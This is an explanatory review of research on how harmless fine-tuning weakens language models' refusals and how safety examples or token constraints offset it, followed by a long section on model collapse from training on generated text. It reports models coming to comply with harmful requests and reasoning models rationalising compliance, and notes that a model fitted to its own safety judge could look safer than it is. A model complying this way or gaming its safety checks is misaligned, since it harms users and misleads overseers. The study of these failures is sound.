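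Harmless data can shift the openings because chat models have also learned stock phrases for harmless requests, such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" The responses in a data set of summaries or database queries skip these phrases and start with the answer. The model assigns those first tokens very low probability, so they produce unusually large updates. Qi, Panda and colleagues suggest that these updates also change the openings of refusals. This fits the timing they found when they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on SAMSum, a set of dialogue summaries. The model's harmful-answer rate rose from 1.5% to 22.1% in the first ten steps and reached only 25.5% after more than 600.

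Cao and colleagues provide independent support. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations, to separate harmful from harmless requests in each original chat model, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probe separated the two kinds about as well as before in all 138 fine-tuned versions. At the last token before the answer begins, it kept a median of 38% of its original separation in the versions that had lost refusals, and 87% in the others. The model still represents the request as harmful, but less of that information reaches the point where the answer starts. This weaker separation is closely associated with the loss of refusals, but the measurement cannot show which causes the other.

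In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) copied activations between a model before fine-tuning and the same model after training on 100 harmless examples, and found that the last layers largely controlled whether it refused. After such training, some of their models gave harmful answers to as many as 85.7% of requests, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. Randomly chosen examples did about as much damage as those whose gradients conflicted most with safety, so removing a few suspicious examples would not have prevented the damage.

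This account fits reasoning models less well. They write out their reasoning before they answer, and the justifications for complying that Yong and Bach found appear several sentences into that reasoning. A shift in the first few tokens may explain why such a model starts to work on a harmful request, but not why its later reasoning overrides an objection it has already raised.

### Updates that look unrelated to safety

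*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the problem in terms of the model's weights. The weights are a point in a space with billions of dimensions, and safety seems to depend on only a few directions in that space. Training on mathematics often weakens refusals, even though a random step would almost always miss those directions. With three billion weights and ten sensitive directions, on average only one 300-millionth of the step's squared length would lie along them.

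Their analysis assumes that the aligned model already gives exactly the ideal distribution of answers on safety questions, so that any change there is a loss. For a small change Δ in the weights, the safety loss is then approximately

½ · ΔᵀFΔ

where F, the Fisher information matrix, records how strongly the model's answers to safety questions respond to movement in each direction. They then define an "alignment instability condition" with three parts:

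- Safety is highly sensitive to a few directions and barely sensitive to the rest.
- The gradient of the new task is at first almost perpendicular to the sensitive directions.
- As the weights move, the gradient turns towards them.

After a short training time t, the change in the weights is

Δ = −t · g + ½t² · Hg + smaller terms

where g is the initial gradient of the new task and H describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. The first term misses the sensitive directions, but the second does not. Springer and colleagues prove that, apart from small corrections, movement along those directions grows at least as fast as t². They conclude that the safety loss grows at least as fast as t⁴ early in training, so doubling a short run would multiply the loss by 16.

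The proof does not establish the paper's claim that damage is inevitable, though the analysis does show how an update that looks unrelated to safety can come to affect it. The formula for the safety loss has an error term that grows with the cube of the total movement, or t³, which is larger than t⁴ for small t. At t = 0.1, t³ is 0.001 and t⁴ is 0.0001. The difference matters in an example with two weights, where the safety loss is ½(x − y²)² and training moves the weights along y = t and x = t². The path starts along y and bends towards x, the sensitive direction at the start, as the condition requires. Yet the safety loss stays at zero because x always equals y² on this path.

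In the experiments, full fine-tuning on 100 GSM8K problems raised the harmfulness of Qwen3-1.7B from 1.24 to 3.42 on a scale from 1 to 5. Llama-3.2-3B rose only from 1.11 to 1.38, and with LoRA it did not get worse. Measuring H took too much computation, so Springer and colleagues instead tested how far the final weight change overlapped with the sensitive directions. In full fine-tuning, the overlap separated dangerous data sets from safe ones with one exception, but with LoRA it did not clearly track harmfulness. These results support the idea that safety depends on a few directions, but they do not test whether the path bends.

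The theory suggests that if a method projects updates away from protected directions, a projection computed only once, before training, may go out of date. The gradient method of Sun and colleagues recomputes its directions every few steps, which should help.

### Mixing in safety examples

Including some refusals in the later training can partly offset this weakening. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues added 250, 500 or 1,000 safety examples to the Alpaca dataset. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful-answer rate was 31.8% after fine-tuning on Alpaca alone. With the added examples it was 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1% respectively, still far above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning.

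Yong and Bach had much more success. They started from the same Qwen model as s1.1-7B and repeated its training on 1,000 worked solutions, adding 50 safety examples from STAR-1, a collection in which a model reasons about a safety policy before it answers. The compliance rate on StrongREJECT fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, with no loss on mathematics and science tests. The same recipe lowered a Llama model's compliance rate from 81.7% to 8.1%.

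The protection has limits. The Qwen model still complied with 19.7% of the requests in WildJailbreak, a set of requests that disguise their purpose. Training the Llama model on all 1,000 STAR-1 examples instead of 50 lowered its compliance rate only from 24.6% to 21.4%. About 37% of the retrained Qwen model's safe answers still contained excuses in the reasoning, so the model had learned to refuse in spite of them. A test of mathematics and science also would not show whether a model had begun to refuse harmless requests.

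The 50 examples may have done more than the earlier 1,000 because they made up a larger share of the training data, nearly 5% of a small set compared with about 2% of Alpaca's 52,000. They also included reasoning, which is where these models go wrong. The starting point may matter too, since Yong and Bach started from a model that still refused harmful requests, whereas other researchers have used STAR-1 to repair models after their reasoning training, with mixed results. In one comparison, it cut StrongREJECT compliance from 54.0% to 3.5% in a DeepSeek model with eight billion weights, but only from 63.6% to 47.9% in one with seven billion.

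### Safety examples that the model writes itself

That comparison comes from *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026). The researchers suspected that training on another model's text was part of the problem. STAR-1 and SafeChain, a similar collection, contain reasoning from larger models, and a small model that learns to imitate it may lose some of its own way of reasoning. Lee and colleagues therefore had each model write its own safety data.

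Their method is a single round of a self-training loop. A frozen copy of the model receives harmful requests with a note that they are harmful and that it should refuse. It also answers harmless requests, without the note. A separate safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3, discards any unsafe answers. The model then trains on the rest with the note removed, starting from its current weights. This training uses no older data, but the model's own answers to harmless requests help preserve what it could already do.

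The note is essential, because training on data generated without it made Qwen3-8B no safer. To build that data, Lee and colleagues sampled five answers per request and kept the request only if all five were safe. A request that the model answers safely half the time passes this test only 3% of the time, so the data consisted mostly of requests the model already handled well.

There is also a mathematical reason to prefer the model's own text. If the classifier accepts a share α of the model's answers to a request, training the model to give only the accepted answers, in their original proportions, requires a KL divergence of −log α from the original model. This is the minimum for any distribution over acceptable answers, and it equals 0.69 nats when half the answers are accepted. Training on another model's answers requires a larger divergence if their proportions differ. The result is exact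 only for the harmless requests, because for the others the note also changes the proportions.

The table compares the methods on two models. HarmBench measures compliance with harmful requests. XSTest, as used here, measures refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous. "Reasoning" is average accuracy on four math and science tests.

| Model and safety data | HarmBench | XSTest | Reasoning |
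|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, none | 38.2% | 0.8% | 74.5% |
| with SafeChain | 43.7% | 2.0% | 73.9% |
| with STAR-1 | 33.7% | 6.8% | 74.6% |
| with its own data | 9.6% | 2.8% | 77.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, none | 52.3% | 0.4% | 67.7% |
| with SafeChain | 44.5% | 1.6% | 64.1% |
| with STAR-1 | 21.3% | 12.0% | 64.5% |
| with its own data | 27.1% | 1.6% | 67.6% |

On the DeepSeek model, STAR-1 prevented more harmful answers than the model's own data did, but it lowered the reasoning score by three points and made the model refuse 12% of the harmless requests. Training on the model's own data had almost no such drawbacks. In the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, it lowered the reasoning score by about one point (from 45.0% to 44.0%) and reduced HarmBench compliance from 68.4% to 40.4%, which is still a poor result.

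Llama-Guard-3 both selected the training answers and judged the HarmBench answers, so a model that learned to satisfy this classifier would look safer than it is. The method also depends on the model still being able to refuse when told to, which may not be true of a model without any earlier safety training. The benefit comes from a single round of training on checked answers. But training a model on its own answers can also weaken its refusals.

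### Holding the first tokens in place

If the damage is concentrated at the start of an answer, a developer could restrict training there and leave the rest free. Qi, Panda and colleagues did this by multiplying the ordinary gradient for the token at position t by

2σ( β_t · [ log π_aligned − log π ] )

where σ is the logistic function, and π_aligned and π are the probabilities that the original and the current model give to that token. The factor is 1 at the start of training and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was originally. A large β_t makes it shrink quickly. When a token has become 2.7 times as likely as before, the factor is 0.24 for β_t = 2 and 0.95 for β_t = 0.1. They used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

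After fine-tuning on dialogue summarisation, Llama-2-7B-Chat then had a harmful-answer rate of 3.2% instead of 23.4%, and its summary quality score fell only from 51.7 to 50.1. After fine-tuning on database queries, the rate was 3.2% instead of 15.4%, again with little loss in performance. The trade-off was worse on GSM8K, where the harmful-answer rate fell from 3.3% to 2.0% and accuracy fell from 41.7% to 37.4%. A strong constraint on every token reduced mathematics accuracy to 2.1%.

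These results are weaker evidence for the first-token account than they appear. When β_t was 0.1 for every token, so that the first tokens got no extra protection, the harmful-answer rate after training on summaries was 3.9% and the quality of the summaries did not suffer. Extra protection for the first tokens made a large difference only when the training data was deliberately harmful. For ordinary data, a mild constraint on all tokens seems to work nearly as well.

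Developers can also design the original safety training to affect more than the first few words of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which an answer starts badly and then turns into a refusal, alongside the model's own answers to harmless instructions. This made the model lose less safety in later harmless fine-tuning, but lowered its win rate on a test of general helpfulness from 51.8% to 49.5%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that preference training in stages suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as standard DPO, with an effect that lasted well beyond the opening tokens.

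## The OPT-125M experiment: nine generations trained on generated text

Harmless fine-tuning weakened refusals even when people had written the training text. Shumailov and colleagues instead measured how well a language model still predicts ordinary writing when each version learns from text generated by the previous one. Their experiment, published in *Nature*, made model collapse widely known, and most later researchers have either copied its design or disputed it.

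Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues at Rice University studied the same question with pictures. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2024, first circulated in 2023), they trained a series of image generators from scratch, each on pictures from its predecessors. Cross-hatched marks appeared on the generated faces and grew stronger with each generation, and the damage was obvious after five. When the researchers sampled only the more typical pictures, quality held up better but variety fell faster. Adding enough new real pictures in every generation prevented the decline.

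### How the loop worked

OPT-125M is a language model from Meta with 125 million weights. The researchers fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and called the result generation 0. They then cut the training articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. They trained generation 1 on these continuations, which together were the same size as the original data set. Generation 1 continued the same blocks to produce the data for generation 2, and so on up to generation 9. They ran the experiment five times with different random seeds.

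In the main condition, each round's generated text replaced all the earlier data, and no verifier checked it. Every round of training began from a pre-trained model, which makes this a reset start. The researchers used real validation text to choose the best-performing model as the base for later generations, and they note that collapse could be more pronounced without this selection.

Human writing still influenced every generation. The prompts always came from the original articles, so a model that predicted perfectly would have reproduced wikitext2, and each new model still relied on Meta's pretraining. If models generated text without prompts, there would be less to keep their output close to human writing.

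The researchers generated the continuations with five-way beam search, which, unlike ordinary sampling, is deterministic. At each step, the program extends the five most probable partial continuations by one token each and keeps the five most probable results. At the end, it returns the most probable continuation.

### What happened to the predictions and the text

Before any fine-tuning, OPT-125M had a perplexity of 115 on wikitext2. Fine-tuning on the real articles produced generation 0, with a perplexity of 34. When no original data was kept, perplexity in later generations rose by 20 to 28 points, to roughly 54 to 62. These models were much worse than generation 0 at predicting Wikipedia text, but still much better than the untuned model. Measured by average loss per token (the logarithm of perplexity), they kept between 50% and 62% of generation 0's improvement.

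In a second condition, each round's training data included a random 10% of the original data, and the degradation was minor. The plot for this condition runs from 32 to 42, against 35 to 60 for the other. The researchers also trained for ten passes through the data instead of five, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the retained text, though it is hard to see why extra passes through generated text would help.

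The first model, trained on real text, then scored what the later generations wrote. More and more passages had low perplexity, but the later generations also produced a long tail of passages that the first model would almost never have written. The output was becoming more predictable overall while picking up new errors.

One prompt, about who designed medieval English church towers, shows both changes:

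- Generation 0 stays on the subject of architecture, though it already dates an 18th-century church to the late 19th century.
- Generation 1 moves to St Peter's Basilica, which it places in Rome or Buenos Aires, and starts to repeat itself about Pope Innocent.
- Generation 5 abandons churches for a list of two dozen languages.
- Generation 9 lists jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

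Lists like these are easy to continue because each entry makes another of the same form more likely. The model also wouldn't have learned about blue-tailed jackrabbits from any Wikipedia article. But this is a single chosen example, so it doesn't show how often the ninth generation wrote nonsense.

### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues attribute model collapse to three kinds of error.

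The main error comes from finite samples. A sample never exactly matches the distribution it came from, and the next model learns from the sample. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of rolling a fair die ten times without getting a 2, which happens about 16% of the time. Reweighting the die to match those rolls would give the 2 a probability of zero. This error disappears as the sample size approaches infinity.

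Limited expressiveness means that the model cannot represent the true distribution even with unlimited data. Suppose the data form two bell curves, centred on −3 and 3, each with a variance of 1, and the model can only represent a single bell curve. Its best fit has a mean of 0 and a variance of 10, so it assigns the highest probability to values near 0, which are rare in the data. On its own, this error occurs only once, because the next model can represent a single bell curve and copies the mistake without adding to it.

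Imperfect learning is error that comes from the training procedure itself, such as bias in how the algorithm searches for good weights or a poorly chosen objective. It would remain even with unlimited data and a network that could represent anything. For instance, a model that overfits may assign high probability to regions where there was no data. It then generates examples from those regions, and the next model cannot distinguish them from real ones.

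A more expressive network can therefore help or hurt, because it may more closely fit the true distribution or the noise in its predecessor's output.

### How rare items disappear

The effect of finite samples is simple enough to calculate. Suppose a phrase turns up in each sampled sentence with probability q. One sentence lacks it with probability 1 − q, so if the sentences are independent, all M of them lack it with probability

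(1 − q)^M ≈ e^(−Mq)

If a phrase appears in one of every 1,000 sentences on average, the chance that a sample of 1,000 sentences doesn't contain it is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. When the phrase's frequency q is small, this chance depends almost entirely on Mq, the expected number of copies in a sample of M sentences. A phrase ten times rarer is therefore about as likely to be missing from a sample ten times larger.

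If the phrase survives, its frequency has usually changed. Should it turn up twice, the next model gives it a probability of 2 in 1,000; should it turn up once, it faces the same 37% risk again. Once the count reaches zero it stays there. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how the risk builds up. For a rare item with λ expected copies at the start, the chance that it has vanished by round k is very nearly

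e^(−λ·g_k), with g_1 = 1 and g_(k+1) = 1 − e^(−g_k)

By the ninth round, g is about 0.19, which gives these figures:

| Expected copies at the start | Gone after one round | Gone after nine rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 83% |
| 3 | 5% | 57% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 15% |
| 100 | practically never | practically never |

The expected number of copies of a phrase stays the same from round to round. A phrase that starts with one expected copy is absent after nine rounds in 83% of cases, so in the other 17% it has nearly six copies on average. Replacement makes most rare phrases disappear and a few of them much too common.

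Shumailov and colleagues give the probability of losing an item with original share q as 1 − q, which is 99.9% for the one-in-1,000 phrase. This is the chance that the item disappears at some point in an endless run, not in a single round. Such a run always ends with one item filling the whole sample. Because each item's average share never changes, its chance of being the one that remains equals its original share, q.

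Language models do not copy the frequencies of whole phrases, but the formula applies slightly beyond models that do. Suresh and colleagues tested it on n-gram models, which predict a word from the few words before it by counting, starting from wikitext2 and generating a million tokens per round. The formula closely tracked the share of the vocabulary that survived, even in models that used several preceding words.

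This looks more worrying for rare items than for total collapse, in which only one item remains. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Position* that the number of rounds until total collapse grows in proportion to the sample size multiplied by the entropy (a measure of variety) of the original distribution. They estimate that with as much text as the web holds, developers could train trillions of models before noticing its onset. That seems right, and it is a good reason not to fear total collapse. But a rare item's risk of disappearing depends on its own number of copies and hardly at all on the size of the corpus. Under strict replacement, a fact expected to appear once in a corpus of a quadrillion tokens still has a 37% chance of vanishing in the first round.

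### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

The other standard example replaces phrases with numbers. Draw n numbers from a normal distribution (a bell curve), estimate its mean and variance from them, draw n new numbers from a normal distribution with those estimates, and repeat. The usual variance estimate divides by n − 1 instead of n, which makes it unbiased: too high in some samples, too low in others, and right on average. Each round then multiplies the variance by a random factor,

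new variance = old variance · χ² / (n − 1)

where χ² is the sum of n − 1 squared draws from a standard normal distribution. The average of χ² is n − 1, so the factor averages exactly 1. Across many runs of the loop, the average variance therefore stays at its starting value forever.

Yet the variance eventually shrinks in nearly every run. With 100 samples a round, the factor is typically about 14.2% above or below 1. A 14.2% rise followed by a 14.2% fall leaves about 98% of the variance, because 1.142 × 0.858 ≈ 0.98. After fifty such pairs, or 100 rounds, about 36% is left, because 0.98^50 ≈ 0.36. More exactly, the logarithm of the factor averages −0.0101, so after 100 rounds the median run has e^(−1.01), or about 36%, of its original variance.

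The average and the median differ because variance can grow without limit but cannot fall below zero. After 100 rounds, roughly a quarter of the runs have more variance than they started with, and one in twenty has nearly four times as much. These wide runs keep the average up while the median falls. With more rounds they become rarer and more extreme, and after 1,000 rounds the median variance is about 0.004% of the original. The variance of any single run goes to zero with probability 1. A developer trains only one series of models, so the median is the better guide.

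The mean wanders too, by a random step in each round whose variance is the current variance divided by n. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the expected squared distance between the original distribution and the refitted one grows without limit, even as the variance goes to zero. It would be natural to blame the vanishing tails for that growing distance, but Schaeffer and colleagues show that it comes entirely from the wandering mean. (They give the contribution of the spread as zero in the limit. It is in fact finite and positive, which does not affect their argument.)

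The infinite expected distance is again an average over runs. Suresh and colleagues prove that in any single run the mean settles at a finite value, because its steps shrink along with the variance. In the few runs where the variance stays large for a long time, the mean also drifts far, and these runs drive the expected distance to infinity.

Over nine rounds, the typical run loses about 9% of its variance with 100 samples per round and less than 0.1% with 10,000. Text has many more rare items than a bell curve, so these losses should appear sooner. Even so, chance losses from sampling seem too slow to explain a rise in perplexity of more than 50% within nine rounds, and the design of the experiment suggests another cause.

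### Beam search

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 60% to one continuation of a prompt and 40% to another. Random sampling over many similar prompts would pass both on to the next generation in about those proportions. Beam search picks the 60% continuation every time, so the other disappears in one generation, however large the data set is. The derivations for rare items and bell curves assume random sampling, so they describe a slower process than the one OPT-125M went through.

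Decoding, the method of picking tokens from the model's probabilities, makes a large difference in other experiments. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) notes that random decoding methods produce less repetitive and more human-like text than beam search. *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning* (2026) compares two sampling temperatures. At a temperature of 1, the program samples from the model's own probabilities, and lower temperatures favour likely tokens more. In a small language model of an older type, with data accumulating from round to round, the loss on real text rose about 90 times as fast at 0.7 as at 1, where the loop was almost harmless. Beam search favours likely text even more strongly than a temperature of 0.7 does. The picture generators at Rice also lost variety faster when the researchers favoured typical samples.

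The generated text contained many repeated phrases, so Shumailov and colleagues reran the experiment with a repetition penalty of 2.0. Perplexity doubled compared with the original experiment. They conclude that repetition did not cause the collapse, and that the models remained at least as susceptible without it.

The test rules out the simplest explanation, that the models merely learned to repeat themselves, but it still used beam search. The repetition penalty pushed the search towards continuations to which the model assigned lower probability, and the next generation was trained on those. Ordinary prose has to repeat words such as "the" and "of", so a strong penalty damages good sentences as well as bad ones. Random sampling at a temperature of 1 would have been a much more informative comparison.

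### Discarded data

The most common objection is that no developer would throw away the original text. *Comments on Shumailov et al*, by one of the researchers behind a rival experiment, points out that real training sets grow from one model to the next, with new synthetic text added to the old text instead of replacing it. When data accumulates this way, the error no longer grows without limit.

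The 10% condition supports part of the critics' objection, because degradation was minor even though the other 90% of the training data was generated text. Under full replacement, a phrase that occurs in only one passage of the original cannot return once it is lost, unless the pre-trained weights or the prompts preserve it. When each round includes a fresh random tenth of the original, that passage has a 10% chance of returning in any given round and a 61% chance of returning at least once in nine rounds.

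In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) reach a similar conclusion in theory for a related case. They study bell curves with accumulating data, where each new batch mixes model output with fresh real samples. They prove that any fixed share of real samples, however small, eventually brings the estimates back to the true values, but recovery slows once more than half of each batch is synthetic and can become extremely slow. In the OPT experiment, the 10% came from the old articles, so it could preserve what they contained but add nothing new.

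Whether replacement is unrealistic depends on the kind of training. Schaeffer and colleagues judge experiments by how closely they resemble the pretraining of the largest models on web text, and the main condition resembles it poorly. Shumailov and colleagues invited that comparison by asking what will happen to future versions of GPT as generated text fills the web. But they ran a fine-tuning experiment, and developers who fine-tune in a loop often do discard the previous round's text. Lin and colleagues did so in their rejection sampling, though they used a reward model to choose the answers. In Science News' *Here’s why turning to AI to train future AIs*, Shumailov says that ordinary users of the big companies' products are unlikely to be affected, and that the danger is to people who build models on a smaller scale.

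### A small model and nine rounds

OPT-125M was tiny even in 2024. Shumailov and colleagues write that they could easily repeat the work with larger models trained from scratch, but chose not to because of the carbon dioxide this would emit. They may well be right that it could easily be repeated, but that is a prediction. A small model has more trouble representing Wikipedia, so limited expressiveness probably contributed more to collapse here than it would in a large model. However, *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025), which uses the same model and data before moving to a model with 350 million weights, cites research suggesting that larger models and data sets may even amplify collapse.

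The loop also does damage with data other than Wikipedia text. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) reports a ten-generation version that used 50,000 samples of Python code and again replaced the data each round. The first fine-tuned model's perplexity on later generations' code increased on average and became more spread out. In the OPT experiment, much of the later text became easier for the first model to predict, so the same kind of loop can either raise or lower that model's perplexity.

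Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that nine rounds are few for a theory about what happens in the limit. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, perplexity on real text in the 2023 version of the experiment rose at first, then fell and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. The increase was larger in the *Nature* version, at 20 to 28 points on a base of 34. A plateau would suggest that the damage has a limit, but it may be specific to this design, which uses human prompts and resets the starting model each round. A 15-generation run in *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning* ended with a perplexity of about 1,960 on wikitext2, or about 980 with the paper's proposed remedy.

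Schaeffer and colleagues count eight definitions of model collapse in the research literature. They argue that the 2023 result meets one of them, the appearance of text that the real data would never contain, but fails three others because the error did not grow without limit, distinct kinds of text did not vanish or blur together, and the tails did not disappear. The higher plateau would still count as collapse under a stricter definition in their list, which includes any increase in error on real data. Their point about unlimited error is fair, but the experiment gives little evidence either way about the tails, because average perplexity depends mostly on common words and nobody counted which rare names, facts or constructions survived to generation 9.

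In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained small image generators on pictures of clothing for six rounds, mixing fresh real pictures with the previous model's output, some of it deliberately distorted. At the end, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share.

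## The TinyStories experiment: replacing old data or keeping it

In the OPT-125M experiment, each round's text replaced all earlier data, and critics objected that developers seldom throw their data away. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues tested this objection in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They ran two versions of the same self-training loop, one that kept the old data and one that replaced it, and the models got worse only in the version that replaced it.

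### One loop, two ways of handling data

The original data was TinyStories, a collection of about 470 million tokens of short stories at a kindergarten reading level. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories, so even the "real" text was machine-generated. A network with fewer than ten million weights can learn to write simple, coherent English from this data, which makes it practical to train a long series of models.

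The researchers used a GPT-2 model with 9 million parameters and Llama 2 models with 12, 42 and 125 million. The first model in each series trained for one pass on TinyStories, then generated a collection of stories of the same size. The next model trained either on that collection alone (the replace condition) or on TinyStories plus every collection generated so far (the accumulate condition). No verifier checked the stories. Unlike the OPT models, every model started from random weights, with no earlier pretraining.

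The table gives the loss on unseen stories, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity. The sampling temperature was 1.0 unless the table gives another value.

| Model | First model | Fourth, data kept | Fourth, data replaced | Tenth, data replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9M | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| GPT-2, 9M, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 12M | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | – |
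| Llama 2, 42M | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 | – |
| Llama 2, 125M | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – |

When new data replaced the old, the GPT-2 model's perplexity rose from about 6 to 18 by the tenth model. Larger networks did little better, and by the fourth model the loss had risen by 0.5 to 0.7 at every size. The eighth 125-million-parameter model trained this way produced the nonsense phrase "Grandma's possibilitant".

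The lower temperature did far more damage. Sampling at 0.3 raises each probability to the power 1/0.3, or about 3.3, and rescales the results. If two words have probabilities of 60% and 40%, one round changes them to 79% and 21%, and a second to 99% and 1%. By the tenth model, perplexity was about 19,000, compared with about 50,000 for a model that gives every token in GPT-2's vocabulary the same probability.

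Yet when the old data was kept, lowering the temperature made almost no difference. The original stories still made up a quarter of the fourth model's training data, so a word that followed a phrase 40% of the time in TinyStories would follow it at least 10% of the time in that data. That alone would still allow some increase in loss, so perhaps the models also used a story's opening to distinguish originals from the blander copies, and predicted the rest accordingly.

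Accumulation also gives later models more text, which might have explained its success. To check, the researchers had the latest model generate a purely synthetic set as large as the accumulated pool. The fourth GPT-2 model trained this way had a loss of 2.18, compared with 2.39 under ordinary replacement and 1.74 under accumulation. Size therefore accounts for about a third of the difference between replacement and accumulation, and the contents of the data account for the rest.

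Loss fell slightly under accumulation, from 1.82 to 1.74, probably because of longer training rather than the generated text itself. The fourth model makes one pass through four times as much text, so it gets about four times as many updates. In a smaller run, the researchers used only a fifth of TinyStories. One pass through that fifth gave a loss of 2.56, and one pass through the pool after adding three batches of generated stories gave 2.28. Three passes through the original fifth gave 1.99, a much larger improvement from less training.

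### Molecules and faces

Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the comparison with other kinds of data. For a model that generates the shapes of drug molecules, replacing the old data raised the loss sharply in the first synthetic round and hardly at all after that, while keeping the old data and adding to it held the loss roughly constant.

The results for faces were less reassuring. Under replacement, an image generator ended up producing a single face. Under accumulation, its error still rose, though much more slowly. Its pictures kept broad differences such as gender, but details such as glasses became rare. The same model could still draw glasses and hats when the researchers gave it real photographs to reconstruct, so it had kept the ability to represent these details but seldom used it when generating pictures.

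### Why the error stops growing

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with linear regression, building on earlier work by Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe. In the original data, each label is a weighted sum of d input features plus random noise with variance s². The first model estimates the weights from T examples. It then relabels the same inputs, with fresh noise of the same variance, for the next model to learn from. The test error is the average squared difference between a model's predictions and the noiseless truth. For independent, standardised features and T of at least d + 2, the nth model's expected error under replacement is

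n · s²d / (T − d − 1)

and under accumulation it is

(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) · s²d / (T − d − 1)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, however many rounds follow.

Under replacement, each model inherits its predecessor's error and adds new noise, so the squared error grows by the same amount each round. Under accumulation, the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the pool. The older data alone would reproduce the previous estimate exactly, so the new noise moves the estimate by only 1/n as much and adds 1/n² as much to the squared error. If the developer instead takes n times as many examples from the latest model and discards the rest, the noise averages out better but the inherited error remains. Each round then adds 1/n as much to the squared error, and the total grows with the logarithm of n.

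With s² = 1, d = 10 and T = 111, the first model has an error of 0.1, and later models have these:

| Data handling | Tenth model | Hundredth model |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | 1.0 | 10 |
| Replace with a growing synthetic set | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Accumulate | 0.155 | 0.163 |

The error in this loop does not fall below the first model's 0.1, because no new information about the truth enters the loop. In *From Collapse to Improvement*, Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026) criticise accumulation because it cannot make the models better, even though it prevents collapse.

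### A fixed training budget

If data accumulates, the hundredth model trains on a hundred times as much data as the first, which would be too expensive for most developers. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse or Thrive*, therefore added a condition in which all data is kept but each model trains on a subset of fixed size. They tested it on bell curves, a more flexible method of estimating distributions, and language-model fine-tuning, all without a verifier. In all these settings, models collapsed when new data replaced the old and stayed stable when they trained on all the accumulated data. When each model trained on a fixed-size subset, the loss rose slowly.

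A fixed budget dilutes the original data as generated text accumulates. If a phrase occurs ten times in the original text and the pool is ten times as large after nine rounds, a random subset the size of the original set will miss all ten original copies about 35% of the time. Copies in the generated text may still preserve the phrase, which would help explain why the decline is gradual. Schaeffer and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Kazdan's, write that the loss seems to stabilise in this condition but that nobody has proved it. A developer can avoid the dilution by reserving part of every round's training set for original text, as Shumailov and colleagues did with 10%.

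### Fast collapse with all the old data kept

A limit on the error in linear regression does not guarantee one for other models. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, analysed maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the parameters that make the training data most probable. Pretraining a language model approximates this method. In their loop, batches of equal size are added without a verifier, and each round fits the model to all the data accumulated so far.

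Their positive result covers models whose predictions change smoothly with their parameters. With m examples per round and d parameters, the distance from the true parameters is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

C · √( log(4d/δ) / m )

where C is a constant that does not depend on the number of rounds. The batch size m must grow with the number of rounds, but only like a power of its logarithm. The models therefore stay close to the truth even when original data has become a tiny fraction of the pool.

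Without smoothness, collapse can happen at the second fit. In Barzilai and Shamir's example, the true distribution is uniform between 0 and 1. The first model slightly underestimates the upper end, as any fit to a finite sample will. In this family of models, a model with that error also has a probability of about 1/(4m) of producing a number between 2 and 3. The first model is still excellent, but when it generates m numbers, at least one falls in that range about one time in five.

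The family also includes models with an extremely narrow spike of probability, and the narrowest spikes occur only when the parameters are far from the truth. The second fit places such a spike on the stray number, making it so probable that the gain outweighs a worse fit to everything else, including all the original data. A second example works for every batch size, and in that example the number of rounds before collapse can grow as slowly as log(log m).

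Barzilai and Shamir call these examples artificial and doubt that collapse could happen so fast without such extreme sensitivity to small changes. They also argue that neural networks mostly satisfy the conditions of the positive result, at least approximately. Two of those conditions are hard to accept for a large language model. The first is that some setting of the weights reproduces the original distribution exactly, which rules out error from limited expressiveness. The second is that every direction of change in the weights noticeably affects the predictions, but many directions in a large network barely affect them. The positive result makes the stability in the TinyStories experiment less surprising, but it doesn't guarantee that a frontier model would be stable.

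### A small share of flawed data

In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025) reach a conclusion that seems to contradict the accumulation experiments. In their regression setting, as little as one synthetic example per thousand can cause collapse, by which they mean that larger training sets stop improving performance.

The analysis covers a single round of training on a mixture, with no loop. As Barzilai and Shamir point out, the synthetic labels come from a predictor that differs from the real one, and this predictor doesn't improve as the training set grows. Suppose its mean squared error is c², and it supplies a share p of the labels. With unlimited data, ordinary regression settles on a weighted average of the true and flawed predictors, which has an error of

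p² · c²

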